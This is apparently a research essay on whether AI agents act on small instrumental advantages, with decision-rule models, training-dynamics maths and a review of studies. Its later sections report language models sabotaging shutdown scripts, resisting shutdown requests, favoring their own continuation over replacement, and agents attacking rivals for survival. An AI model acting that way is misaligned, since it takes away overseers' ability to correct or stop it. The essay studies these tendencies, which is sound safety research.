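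An exact maximizer chooses the better option however small the margin, and the size of the margin determines only how much it would give up for that option. If the battery raises the robot's chance of success from 0.90 to 0.92, the robot should accept up to about a 2.2% risk of ruining the delivery to get it. Thorstad notes that many arguments that an agent will pursue something because it is useful assume roughly this kind of agent, and the assumption may not hold.

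### One margin under seven rules

Suppose the route is long enough that taking the battery raises the chance of arriving on time from 0.80 to 0.90, a margin of 0.1. The robot can only take the battery or leave it. The table shows how often it takes the battery under each of seven rules, at this margin and others.

| How the robot chooses | No margin | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit rule, temperature 1 | 50% | 50.2% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
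| Logit rule, temperature 0.01 | 50% | 73.1% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Best option, with a coin flip on 10% of trips | 50% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Logit rule, temperature 1, with a 1% prior tendency to take it | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Coin flip unless the margin exceeds 0.2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Lexicographic rule, with an earlier cue against the detour | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Habit of setting off at once | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

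A temperature of 1 is very high for utilities that run from 0 to 1. At that temperature, the robot would choose certain success over certain failure only 73% of the time, so we can rule out a logit rule this noisy if the robot is generally good at its job. But being good at its job doesn't show how the robot responds to small differences in utility, because logit noise and random lapses can look alike when differences are large. When the difference is 0.3, a robot takes the better of two routes 95% of the time whether it follows a logit rule with a temperature of about 0.1 or flips a coin on 10% of trips. When the difference is 0.01, the robot following the logit rule takes the better route only 52.5% of the time, while the one that sometimes flips a coin still takes it 95% of the time.

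The prior tendency in the fourth row could come from a penalty for deviating from a reference policy that rarely takes the battery. The margin still multiplies the odds by e^0.1, or about 1.105, but the odds start at 1 to 99, so the probability rises only from 1% to about 1.1%.

The result for a robot with a threshold depends on what it does when it can't tell the options apart. The table is for a robot that then picks either option with equal probability. If the robot instead sets off at once by default, it never takes the battery at a margin of 0.1. An agent with a preferential gap could behave either way.

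In the last two rows, how often a policy takes resources depends on which heuristic or habit it has. A robot whose first cue is whether a battery is within reach takes the battery whatever the margin, and so does a robot with a habit of picking up batteries. These accounts therefore predict that the robot's behavior won't follow the margin, so it could take resources too often as easily as too rarely.

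Limited resources can also produce this kind of excess. Suppose half of the robot's trips are long, with a margin of 0.1, and half are short, with a margin of −0.005. Taking the battery every time gains an average of 0.0475 per trip. Working out each trip's length and taking the battery only on long ones gains 0.05. If working out the length lowers utility by more than 0.0025 per trip, the best rule the robot can run is to take the battery every time. An observer who watched only the short trips would think the robot wanted batteries for their own sake.

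### A thousand trips, or one standing rule

The predictions also depend on how many situations each of the robot's decisions covers. If it makes 1,000 trips and applies the logit rule at temperature 1 to each, it will take the battery 525 times, give or take 16. That is hard to distinguish from coin flips, which would average 500.

Now suppose the robot chooses once between always taking the battery and never taking it. The 1,000 margins of 0.1 add up to 100, so the odds in favor of "always" are e^100 to 1, and the robot is nearly certain to choose it. If the robot instead decides for ten trips at a time, each decision has a margin of 1, and it takes the battery about 73% of the time. If it decides for 100 trips at a time, the margin is 10, and it takes the battery over 99.99% of the time.

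A margin of 100 also easily overcomes a 1% prior tendency and a threshold of 0.2. But with a 10% chance of a lapse, the robot still has a 5% chance of choosing the wrong rule, and it will then be wrong on all 1,000 trips. Adding up margins makes no difference to a lexicographic rule or a habit that ignores the battery.

A small margin can have only a small effect even when the randomness applies to whole policies, as it does in the Boltzmann policy distribution. There are 2^1000 ways of taking or leaving the battery on 1,000 trips. If the robot draws one of these plans by the logit rule, using each plan's total utility, it again takes the battery about 525 times. Always taking it is the single most probable plan, but vastly more plans take it about half the time. Since the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, drawing a plan this way is equivalent to making a separate logit choice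 on each trip. The robot's choice was nearly certain in the earlier case because it had only two rules to choose from.

A neural policy's behavior depends on which situations it treats alike. If a network cannot distinguish two trips, it must have the same tendency on both. A language model might write itself a standing instruction and follow it on every later trip, which is close to making a single choice between general rules.

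General rules also apply in cases where they do harm. If 100 of the robot's trips are long and 900 are short, always taking the battery gains 10 on the long trips and loses 4.5 on the short ones, for a net gain of 5.5. At a temperature of 1, the robot therefore chooses "always" over "never" 99.6% of the time. When it does, it makes 900 unnecessary detours. If it judged each trip separately, it would take the battery on just under half of the short ones.

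### Counting the goals that favor survival

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that a tendency to keep options open doesn't require maximization. Their result covers many ways of choosing, including some that have little to do with utility.

Their main example comes from Pac-Man, a video game in which the player avoids ghosts in a maze. If Pac-Man goes left, he meets a ghost and dies. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest utility in only two of the six possible orders, so an exact maximizer survives under the other four.

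In any order where death is best, exchanging death's utility with the cherry's makes the cherry best, so Pac-Man survives. Exchanging death's utility with the apple's instead gives a different order in which he also survives. Each order where death is best therefore produces two orders in which he survives, and no two of the original orders produce the same one.

The general theorem replaces utilities with any setting θ that guides a decision rule. Let A be the smaller set of outcomes and B the larger, and let p(A|θ) and p(B|θ) be the probabilities that the agent ends up in each. The rule is retargetable from A to B by a factor of n if, for every setting that makes A more likely, there are n ways of rearranging it that make B more likely, and the rearranged settings never coincide. Among all the rearrangements of any θ, it follows that

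(number with p(B) > p(A)) ≥ n × (number with p(A) > p(B)).

In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. The table shows how often Pac-Man survives under three rules, and each row stands for two of the six orders. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3.

| Utility of death | Exact maximizer | Logit rule, temperature 1 | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0.7% | 50% |
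| 5 | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | over 99.99% | 100% |

The logit chooser favors survival under the same four orders as the exact maximizer. Turner and Tadepalli say that two thirds of the orders also favor survival for the satisficer, but by their own figures, two orders favor survival and four are ties. The inequality still holds because no order favors death. It also holds for an agent that minimizes utility and for one that picks an outcome at random.

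It fails for an agent with a fixed response. If Pac-Man always goes left, he dies no matter how we swap the utilities. A strong prior tendency can have a similar effect. Suppose we weight the logit rule so that Pac-Man has a 99% prior tendency to die, with the remaining 1% shared equally between the fruits. When one fruit has a utility of 10 and death has 5, he survives only 43% of the time. With this weighting, death is more likely than survival under four of the six orders. The proof for the logit rule doesn't apply here because it requires choices to depend only on expected utilities, and these choices also depend on the prior tendency.

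Even where the theorem applies, it counts the goals that favor an option without determining how strongly they favor it. Suppose the utilities are reduced to 0.1, 0.05 and 0, and Pac-Man chooses a direction by comparing death with the better fruit. At a temperature of 1, the chance of survival is 48.8% when death is best, 51.2% when death is in the middle and 52.5% when death is worst. Four of the six orders still favor survival, as the theorem requires, but the average chance is only 50.8%. At a temperature of 0.01, the same four orders favor survival, but the average is about 67%.

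Thorstad raises several objections to an earlier theorem of this kind, by Turner and others, about optimal policies, and he expects many of his remarks to apply to later versions. One is that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about the agent we have. If someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, there is another possible person with these values reversed, but it doesn't follow that the first person could easily have turned out that way. This objection seems right for any policy whose training we know something about, because engineers don't choose its goals by randomly rearranging values. Counting rearrangements is more useful as a starting point when we know almost nothing about the training.

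Another objection is that the theorem's prediction depends on how we count outcomes. Suppose the single state in which a machine is off were replaced with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, which the machine can never leave. In each state it does something pointless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most rearrangements of the machine's values favor going there, so the theorem now predicts something close to voluntary shutdown. We could reply that a sensible agent would treat all these states as nearly the same, but then we can no longer use the number of outcomes to show that machines avoid being switched off. The logit rule has the same problem, because splitting a bus option into a red bus and an otherwise identical blue bus raises the predicted chance of taking a bus, even for a traveler who doesn't care about color.

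The theorem doesn't support noisy maximizers over habits either. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process, which takes in a reward function and produces a policy. A robot may always pick up batteries from habit, but training it with a different reward might have produced a different habit.

They illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room, so changing its reward can't redirect it to the rooms beyond. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores far more of the game, so changing its reward could redirect it to many more outcomes. They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable.

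### Observations that would separate the accounts

Experiments on current language models mostly measure how often instrumental behavior occurs. *SysAdmin* (2026) gave models system administration tasks, and a language model judge found power-seeking in 1.82% of them. The behavior was easy to detect when the researchers explicitly directed models toward instrumental goals, so the low rate isn't simply a failure of measurement. But it doesn't show how the models would respond to a small instrumental advantage. A rate of about 2% could come from a logit rule with a strong prior tendency against seeking power, from lapses, or from a habit that a few tasks trigger.

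*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closer to what we need. It tested whether ten models would violate instructions when doing so was more useful for certain goals. Eight variants of the tasks changed factors such as the stakes, the model's permissions and how useful the violation was. Programs checked the final state of the computer, so the main scores didn't rely on a judge's opinion. Violations were rare, and two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of them. Three tasks accounted for 84.9%.

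Violations are concentrated in three tasks, which shows that they depend on the situation, but both noisy maximization and the heuristic account can explain that. The three tasks may offer larger margins or contain cues that trigger a learned response. Changing how useful the violation is within a task, while keeping the cues the same, would help decide between the two accounts. The study averages 21 runs per model in each variant (1,680 in total), so it could detect only large changes in a single model.

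The effect of a small margin takes far more data to detect. For the difference between 52.5% and 50% to be twice its standard error, an experimenter would need about 3,200 trips with the margin and as many without it. Distinguishing 1.1% from 1.0% by the same standard would take about 77,000 of each. With a language model, it is better to read the probabilities directly if the developer makes them available, or to use larger margins and measure how the effect shrinks as the margin does.

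The scoring can also hide small effects. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tests successive versions of the model OLMo-3 on the benchmark InstrumentalEval, which scores each response from 0 to 1 and counts it as instrumental if the score is above 0.5. If a larger margin moved a typical score from 0.3 to 0.4, the reported rate of instrumental responses wouldn't change.

A better test would vary the margin in small steps and record the log-odds of taking the instrumental option. Under a logit rule, the log-odds rise linearly with the margin, with a slope of 1/T. A prior tendency moves this line up or down without changing its slope, so an experimenter can recognize the same sensitivity in a model that seldom takes the battery and in one that often does. If the policy picks the better option except for occasional lapses, the log-odds jump at zero and are flat on either side.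 If it ignores margins below a threshold, they are flat around zero and jump at the threshold. If it follows a habit, or a lexicographic rule that decides on another cue, they stay flat throughout.

The steps should include negative margins, which are especially useful for revealing habits. If the detour is lengthened until fetching the battery lowers the chance of success by 0.3, a robot following the logit rule at a temperature of 0.1 will take it less than 5% of the time, while a robot with a habit of collecting batteries will take it as often as before.

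A noisy maximizer should respond equally to equal advantages, whatever their source. If a smoother floor in one corridor raises the chance of success by 0.1, the robot should favor that corridor as strongly as it favors a battery that raises the chance by the same amount. A stronger response to the battery would suggest that the robot wants resources for their own sake or reacts to the sight of them, and a weaker one would suggest an aversion to them. Tarsney mentions that an agent might be averse to seeking power even when seeking it would maximize expected utility, and developers may well train such an aversion into language models.

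To test whether the robot ignores a small margin because it can't detect it, the experimenter can tell the robot both probabilities. If missing information was its only limitation, the robot should now respond to the margin. If it was acting from habit or following a rule that stops at an earlier cue, knowing the probabilities shouldn't change its behavior.

The experimenter can also ask the robot to write a standing rule for 1,000 trips and compare that rule with its choices on single trips. If the robot makes both choices by the same logit formula, it may take the battery 52.5% of the time on single trips and still almost always write "always take it". A robot that is equally undecided about the standing rule probably isn't adding up the battery's small advantage over the trips, and a utility function fitted to its single trips would then wrongly predict the rules it writes.

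## Whether training turns a slight advantage into behavior

The delivery robot might take a spare battery without first comparing its chances of success with and without one. If trips with a spare battery earned slightly more reward in training, each such trip could have made the robot a little more likely to take one next time. A network's behavior may therefore result from a slight instrumental advantage even if the network never calculates that advantage when it acts. How much training strengthens the behavior depends on the size of the advantage, the length of training, and how similarly the network treats different situations.

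### The simplest case

Suppose the robot has a score θ₁ for taking the battery and a score θ₂ for leaving it, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Let p be the probability of taking the battery, and let D be its advantage, the difference in expected reward between taking and leaving it. Expected reward is then pD plus a constant. With exact policy gradients, each score changes at a rate equal to the derivative of expected reward:

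dθ₁/dt = p(1 − p)D and dθ₂/dt = −p(1 − p)D.

The log-odds L = θ₁ − θ₂ therefore grow at the rate

dL/dt = 2p(1 − p)D.

One unit of time is the amount of training over which the step sizes add up to 1, so with a step size of 0.01 it is 100 updates. Since 1/(p(1 − p)) equals 2 + e^L + e^(−L), the time needed to move from L₀ to L₁ is the change in

(2L + e^L − e^(−L)) / 2D

between those two values. A probability of 1% corresponds to L = −log 99, or about −4.6, and 50% corresponds to L = 0. Moving from one to the other takes about 54/D. That is 54 units of time if D is 1, but 2,700 if D is 0.02 and 5,400 if D is 0.01. Nearly nine tenths of this time passes before the robot takes the battery even 10% of the time, because the push is weak while p is small.

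If training lasts 1,000 units, the result depends very sharply on the advantage:

| Advantage | Chance of taking the battery, starting from 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2% |
| 0.02 | 1.6% |
| 0.05 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99% |

Nothing inside the robot compares an advantage with a threshold, although an observer might conclude that it ignores advantages below about 0.05. The pattern doesn't fit the logit rule either, because the log-odds rise about 40 times as much at an advantage of 0.1 as at 0.01, and under that rule they would rise ten times as much.

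With unlimited training, the robot would end up taking the battery every time, however small the advantage. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that with exact gradients, the shortfall in expected reward shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. In the two-action case, the shortfall is about 1/(2t) late in training, whatever the value of D.

### Noise, untried actions and penalties

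Real training estimates the gradient from a sample of trips. Suppose the battery raises the chance of arriving on time from 0.90 to 0.92, and the robot takes it on 1% of trips. The robot would need about 74,500 trips, 745 of them with the battery, before the expected difference in on-time rates was twice its standard error. Until then, chance results could easily train the robot to take the battery less often.

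*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) shows that training on sampled rewards can still find the best action when the agent repeatedly faces the same decision. Its upper bound on the shortfall is proportional to 1/D², where D is the advantage, so halving the advantage makes the bound four times as large. The bound also grows if the probability of the best action gets close to zero at any point in training. Actual training may be much faster, since this is only an upper bound.

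Training on sampled trips also can't reward an action the robot never tries. If the robot takes the battery once in 100,000 trips on average, there is a 90% chance that it will never do so in 10,000 trips.

A penalty of weight β for leaving the reference policy stops the shift once the log-odds have risen by D/β. A robot that starts at 1% will therefore reach 50% only if D is more than about 4.6 times β, no matter how long training lasts. Developers may also stop training once average reward levels off, and a small advantage in a few situations hardly affects that average.

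### Action gaps and policy churn

Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms train a network to estimate the value of each action, then take the action with the highest estimate, called the greedy action. The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) states that if each estimate can be wrong by up to Λ, the errors can change the greedy action only where the gap is at most 2Λ. For a battery with an advantage of 0.02, errors of 0.01 are enough to change it. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that a smaller gap makes the wrong choice more likely but also means that less value is lost by making it.

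Slight instrumental advantages probably occur alongside much larger gaps in value between actions, such as the gap between taking a clear corridor and a blocked one, which may make the slight advantages harder to learn. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports strong evidence that algorithms that estimate action values perform worse when the size of these gaps varies greatly between situations. It suggests, but does not confirm, that training pushes the errors in the estimates toward a similar size everywhere, even though small gaps require much more accurate estimates. As a remedy, *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) proposes changing the learning rule to widen the gap between the best action and the others.

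In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often the greedy action, the one the agent estimates to have the highest value, changes during training. They trained two kinds of agent on 15 Atari games. After a single update, the greedy action changed in about 9% of situations for one agent and 6% for the other. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of situations, the median guess was 1,000. Late in training, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of situations per update, even when the agent's scores had stopped improving.

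Small gaps seem to be part of the cause. An algorithm that widens the gaps reduced churn substantially, but adding redundant actions, which have the same effect as existing ones, made little difference. Churn also dropped sharply when Schaul and colleagues kept training only a linear function instead of a deep network. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes the mechanism. Each update is computed from a small batch of situations, but it also changes the network's outputs for other situations because they all share the same weights.

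If the robot were an agent of this kind, whether it took the battery could depend on exactly when training stopped. But churn could also help it discover a small advantage. Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn leads agents to try actions nearly as good as the best one. Their agents still learned well in many games without random exploration, but performance collapsed in most games when the researchers also reduced churn. These results concern greedy agents, whose choice can flip after a tiny change in an estimate. In a softmax policy, such as a language model, the same change would only slightly shift the probabilities.

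### Many small advantages at once

The time of 54/D is for a robot that faces only one kind of situation. Suppose it meets 100 kinds equally often, and each offers some resource with an advantage of 0.01. If the network has separate scores for each kind, each pair of scores gets only a hundredth of the training, so going from 1% to 50% takes about 540,000 units of time. If all the kinds share one pair of scores, every trip adds to the same tendency and the time falls to 5,400.

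A network might have both a shared tendency and separate ones, with their log-odds added. The shared tendency then grows 100 times as fast as each separate one. The robot would learn something like "pick up useful-looking objects" long before it learned anything specific about batteries, and it would apply this rule to objects that never appeared in training.

The same process can teach the robot to take resources where doing so is harmful. Suppose the advantage is 0.02 in 80 situations and −0.03 in the other 20. The average is still 0.01, so the shared tendency grows at first, as before. The separate scores will eventually correct the mistake in the 20 harmful situations, but each changes slowly. If training stops before they do, the robot will collect resources even where that makes it late.

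Pooling therefore doesn't increase the average advantage. If resources helped in half the situations and hurt equally in the other half, no general tendency would develop. Pooling can also work against resource gathering, since a robot that learns to leave other people's tools alone may become more reluctant to pick up batteries. Sharing can also make training less steady. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) finds that when actions share features and the step size is large, expected reward can oscillate or stall before the policy settles on the best action.

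There is some evidence that broad tendencies of this kind can form in language models. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained a model on answers that treat its continued operation as worth preserving, such as answers to the question "Are you alive?", and then tested it in conversations about shutdown, replacement, migration and lockout. In one, the model played a university help-desk assistant during a move to new accounts. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that it stay available throughout the move. The tendency had spread beyond the training questions. However, the model learned it by imitating examples that expressed it openly, which is a much stronger training signal than a slight advantage in reward.

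*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) is also suggestive but inconclusive. Its agents gather resources and tools, and learn to dodge enemies, in a survival and crafting game. But their training objective was empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over its future. This objective rewarded resources directly, so the agents didn't have to learn the resources' value from many small gains on other tasks.

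### Before and after reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning builds up instrumental tendencies, they should become more common as it proceeds. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers released versions from many points in its training. They first trained the model to imitate example answers, then used DPO, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding. Sixteen versions answered the same 76 prompts about topics such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behavior, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was instrumental.

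The share of instrumental answers was 25.0% after imitation and 38.2% after DPO. It reached 46.1% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% in the final version. In a larger model from the same family, tested at only two points, the share fell from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% in the final version.

The peak is the least certain part of this result, because a second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at that point. The overall fall is more reliable. Between the first and last versions of the smaller model, 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental answers and only three started. However, the researchers limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, so if later versions reasoned for longer, more of their answers may have been cut off before the model said what it would do.

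The rewards also did little to encourage instrumental behavior. Avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources doesn't help the model solve a mathematics problem, so the advantage D was probably close to zero. We therefore can't infer much from the fall about training on tasks where more time, money or access would bring more reward.

An earlier result with a different kind of reward suggests the opposite. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and others found in 2023 that more reinforcement learning from human feedback increased models' stated preference for avoiding shutdown. The 2023 study used questionnaires, so it measured what models wrote about shutdown, not how they acted when it was imminent.

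*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested self-preservation through models' decisions instead of asking about their preferences directly. Each of its 1,000 scenarios gave test scores for a deployed system and a possible replacement, whose average score was higher by up to five percentage points. Each model decided every case twice, once in the role of the deployed system and once as the replacement. The self-preservation rate is how often a model kept the deployed system in the first role but favored the replacement in the second. Thirteen of the 23 models had a rate above 40%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 3.5%.

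The rate was 76.6% for Qwen3-30B-Instruct and 33.2% for the Thinking version, which had reinforcement learning for reasoning. But that training may not have changed what the model favors. Switching off written reasoning in the smaller Qwen3-8B raised its rate from 41.6% to 85.6%, so much of the difference between the two larger models could come from reasoning before the choice. The measure is also questionable, because a replacement that isn't yet running has no operation to preserve. Some models may just argue for whichever role the prompt gives them.

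### Self-preservation or ambiguous instructions

In September 2025, Palisade Research reported that several language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. A small replication published by BlueDot, an AI safety training organization, describes the setup. The model solves arithmetic problems by typing commands. After a few problems, a message warns that requesting the next one will shut the machine down. The model can allow the shutdown or interfere with the shutdown script. Palisade found that o4-mini interfered in 23.4% of runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. In the replication, the rate was about 15% over 100 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% to 22%.

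Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the cause was ambiguity, because the instructions didn't clearly say whether the task or the shutdown came first. The replication supports them. With prompts modeled on theirs, which gave shutdown the highest priority, o4-mini didn't interfere in any of 100 runs. (A true rate of up to about 3% could still easily produce that result.)

This is good evidence against a strong habit of avoiding shutdown or a strong desire for survival as such, since either should have persisted when the wording changed. But the original behavior could still have been instrumental. A model that has to finish a set of problems can't finish them once the machine is off, so interfering with shutdown helps it achieve the goal it was given. Instructing it to put shutdown first changes that goal and reverses the sign of the margin. The two sides can therefore agree on these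 results and still disagree about whether clear instructions would control a model that had learned lasting goals of its own in training.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) designed their tests to reduce the ambiguity. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of coding work, told the model who its trusted operator was, and let it check the request's signature. They tested seven models on three collections of 50 recordings, inserting six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for 63,000 tests in all. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% on real developers' sessions. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, by Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2.

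Without a trusted operator or a signature check, Qwen's resistance rate on Terminal-Bench was 47.5%, and Claude Fable 5's was 23.0% instead of zero. Some of this resistance looks like sensible caution. When the researchers hid a shutdown request in the files a model was reading, Qwen never stopped and Fable 5 stopped once in 32 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26.

Doubts about authority can't explain all the failures, though. In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. In about a quarter of the failures in those sessions, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. Another 18.5% were probably slips, in which the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

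Resistance was lowest in all three collections when the task itself had been cancelled. This bears on whether the resistance is instrumental, because finishing a cancelled task is no longer a reason to continue. In the developers' sessions, the rate was 0.3% after a cancellation and 2.7% after a plain request to stop. However, the rate was only 0.4% when the request was made in the name of a human overseer, even though the task was still open, so the wording matters as well.

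### Did any study vary the size of the margin?

None of these evaluations increased an instrumental margin in small, known steps. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave models tasks with a shortcut that was either useful or not. Models took the shortcut in 5.1% of all runs, counting both those where the rules permitted it and those where they forbade it. When the rules permitted it, models took it in about 8% of runs if it was useful and under 1% if it wasn't. When the rules forbade it, blocking the official route raised violations from 4 to 37 out of 210 runs.

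We can roughly convert the second comparison into a temperature. Models completed 98.9% of tasks when the official route was open, so the shortcut could add almost nothing to their chance of success. When the route was blocked, the shortcut was usually the only way to succeed. If success is worth 1, the shortcut's margin rose from about 0 to about 1 while the log-odds of taking it rose by 2.4, which corresponds to a temperature of about 0.4. But two points can't show whether the log-odds rise linearly with the margin, and these averages combine models that behaved very differently. Blocking the route also introduces new cues, such as error messages, that could trigger a learned response.

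Telling the models that success was critical didn't change the rate of violations. This is weak evidence against maximization because the official route was open in that comparison, and a shortcut that barely raises the chance of success gains little even when success matters a lot. Raising the stakes with the official route blocked would be a better test.

Migliarini and colleagues varied how far the replacement outperformed the old system. The self-preservation rate was highest when the replacement's lead was under two points and fell as the lead grew. This resembles a graded response to a margin, but the lead measures what users lose if the old system stays, not what the system could achieve by staying.

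Survival simulations vary how much a resource is worth, though not in controlled steps. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) compares high, medium and low resource levels. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami put two agents next to each other with little energy and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. All their percentages for these trials are multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials for each model and prompt.

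They also told agents to fetch treasure, and three models' compliance fell from 100% to 33% when the route crossed lethal poison. The agents that entered the poison got only about half as far as agents on a safe route, so they probably died before reaching the treasure. If so, avoiding the poison didn't reduce the chance of completing the task.

*Survive at All Costs* (2026) changed only the wording. Every model tested made more risky choices under threat when added text stressed the mission, the model's own value or its long-term interests, but none of these additions creates an advantage of known size.

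All of these studies also tested finished models, so they couldn't show whether a small advantage in training produces a general tendency. An experimenter could find out by training copies of a small network with advantages of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 for collecting useful objects. Some copies would train on one kind of object and others on a hundred kinds, with the same total amount of training. The experimenter would then test every copy with an unfamiliar, useless object. If small advantages combine across kinds of object, the copies trained on many kinds should pick it up more often than those trained on one, and the difference should grow with the advantage in training.
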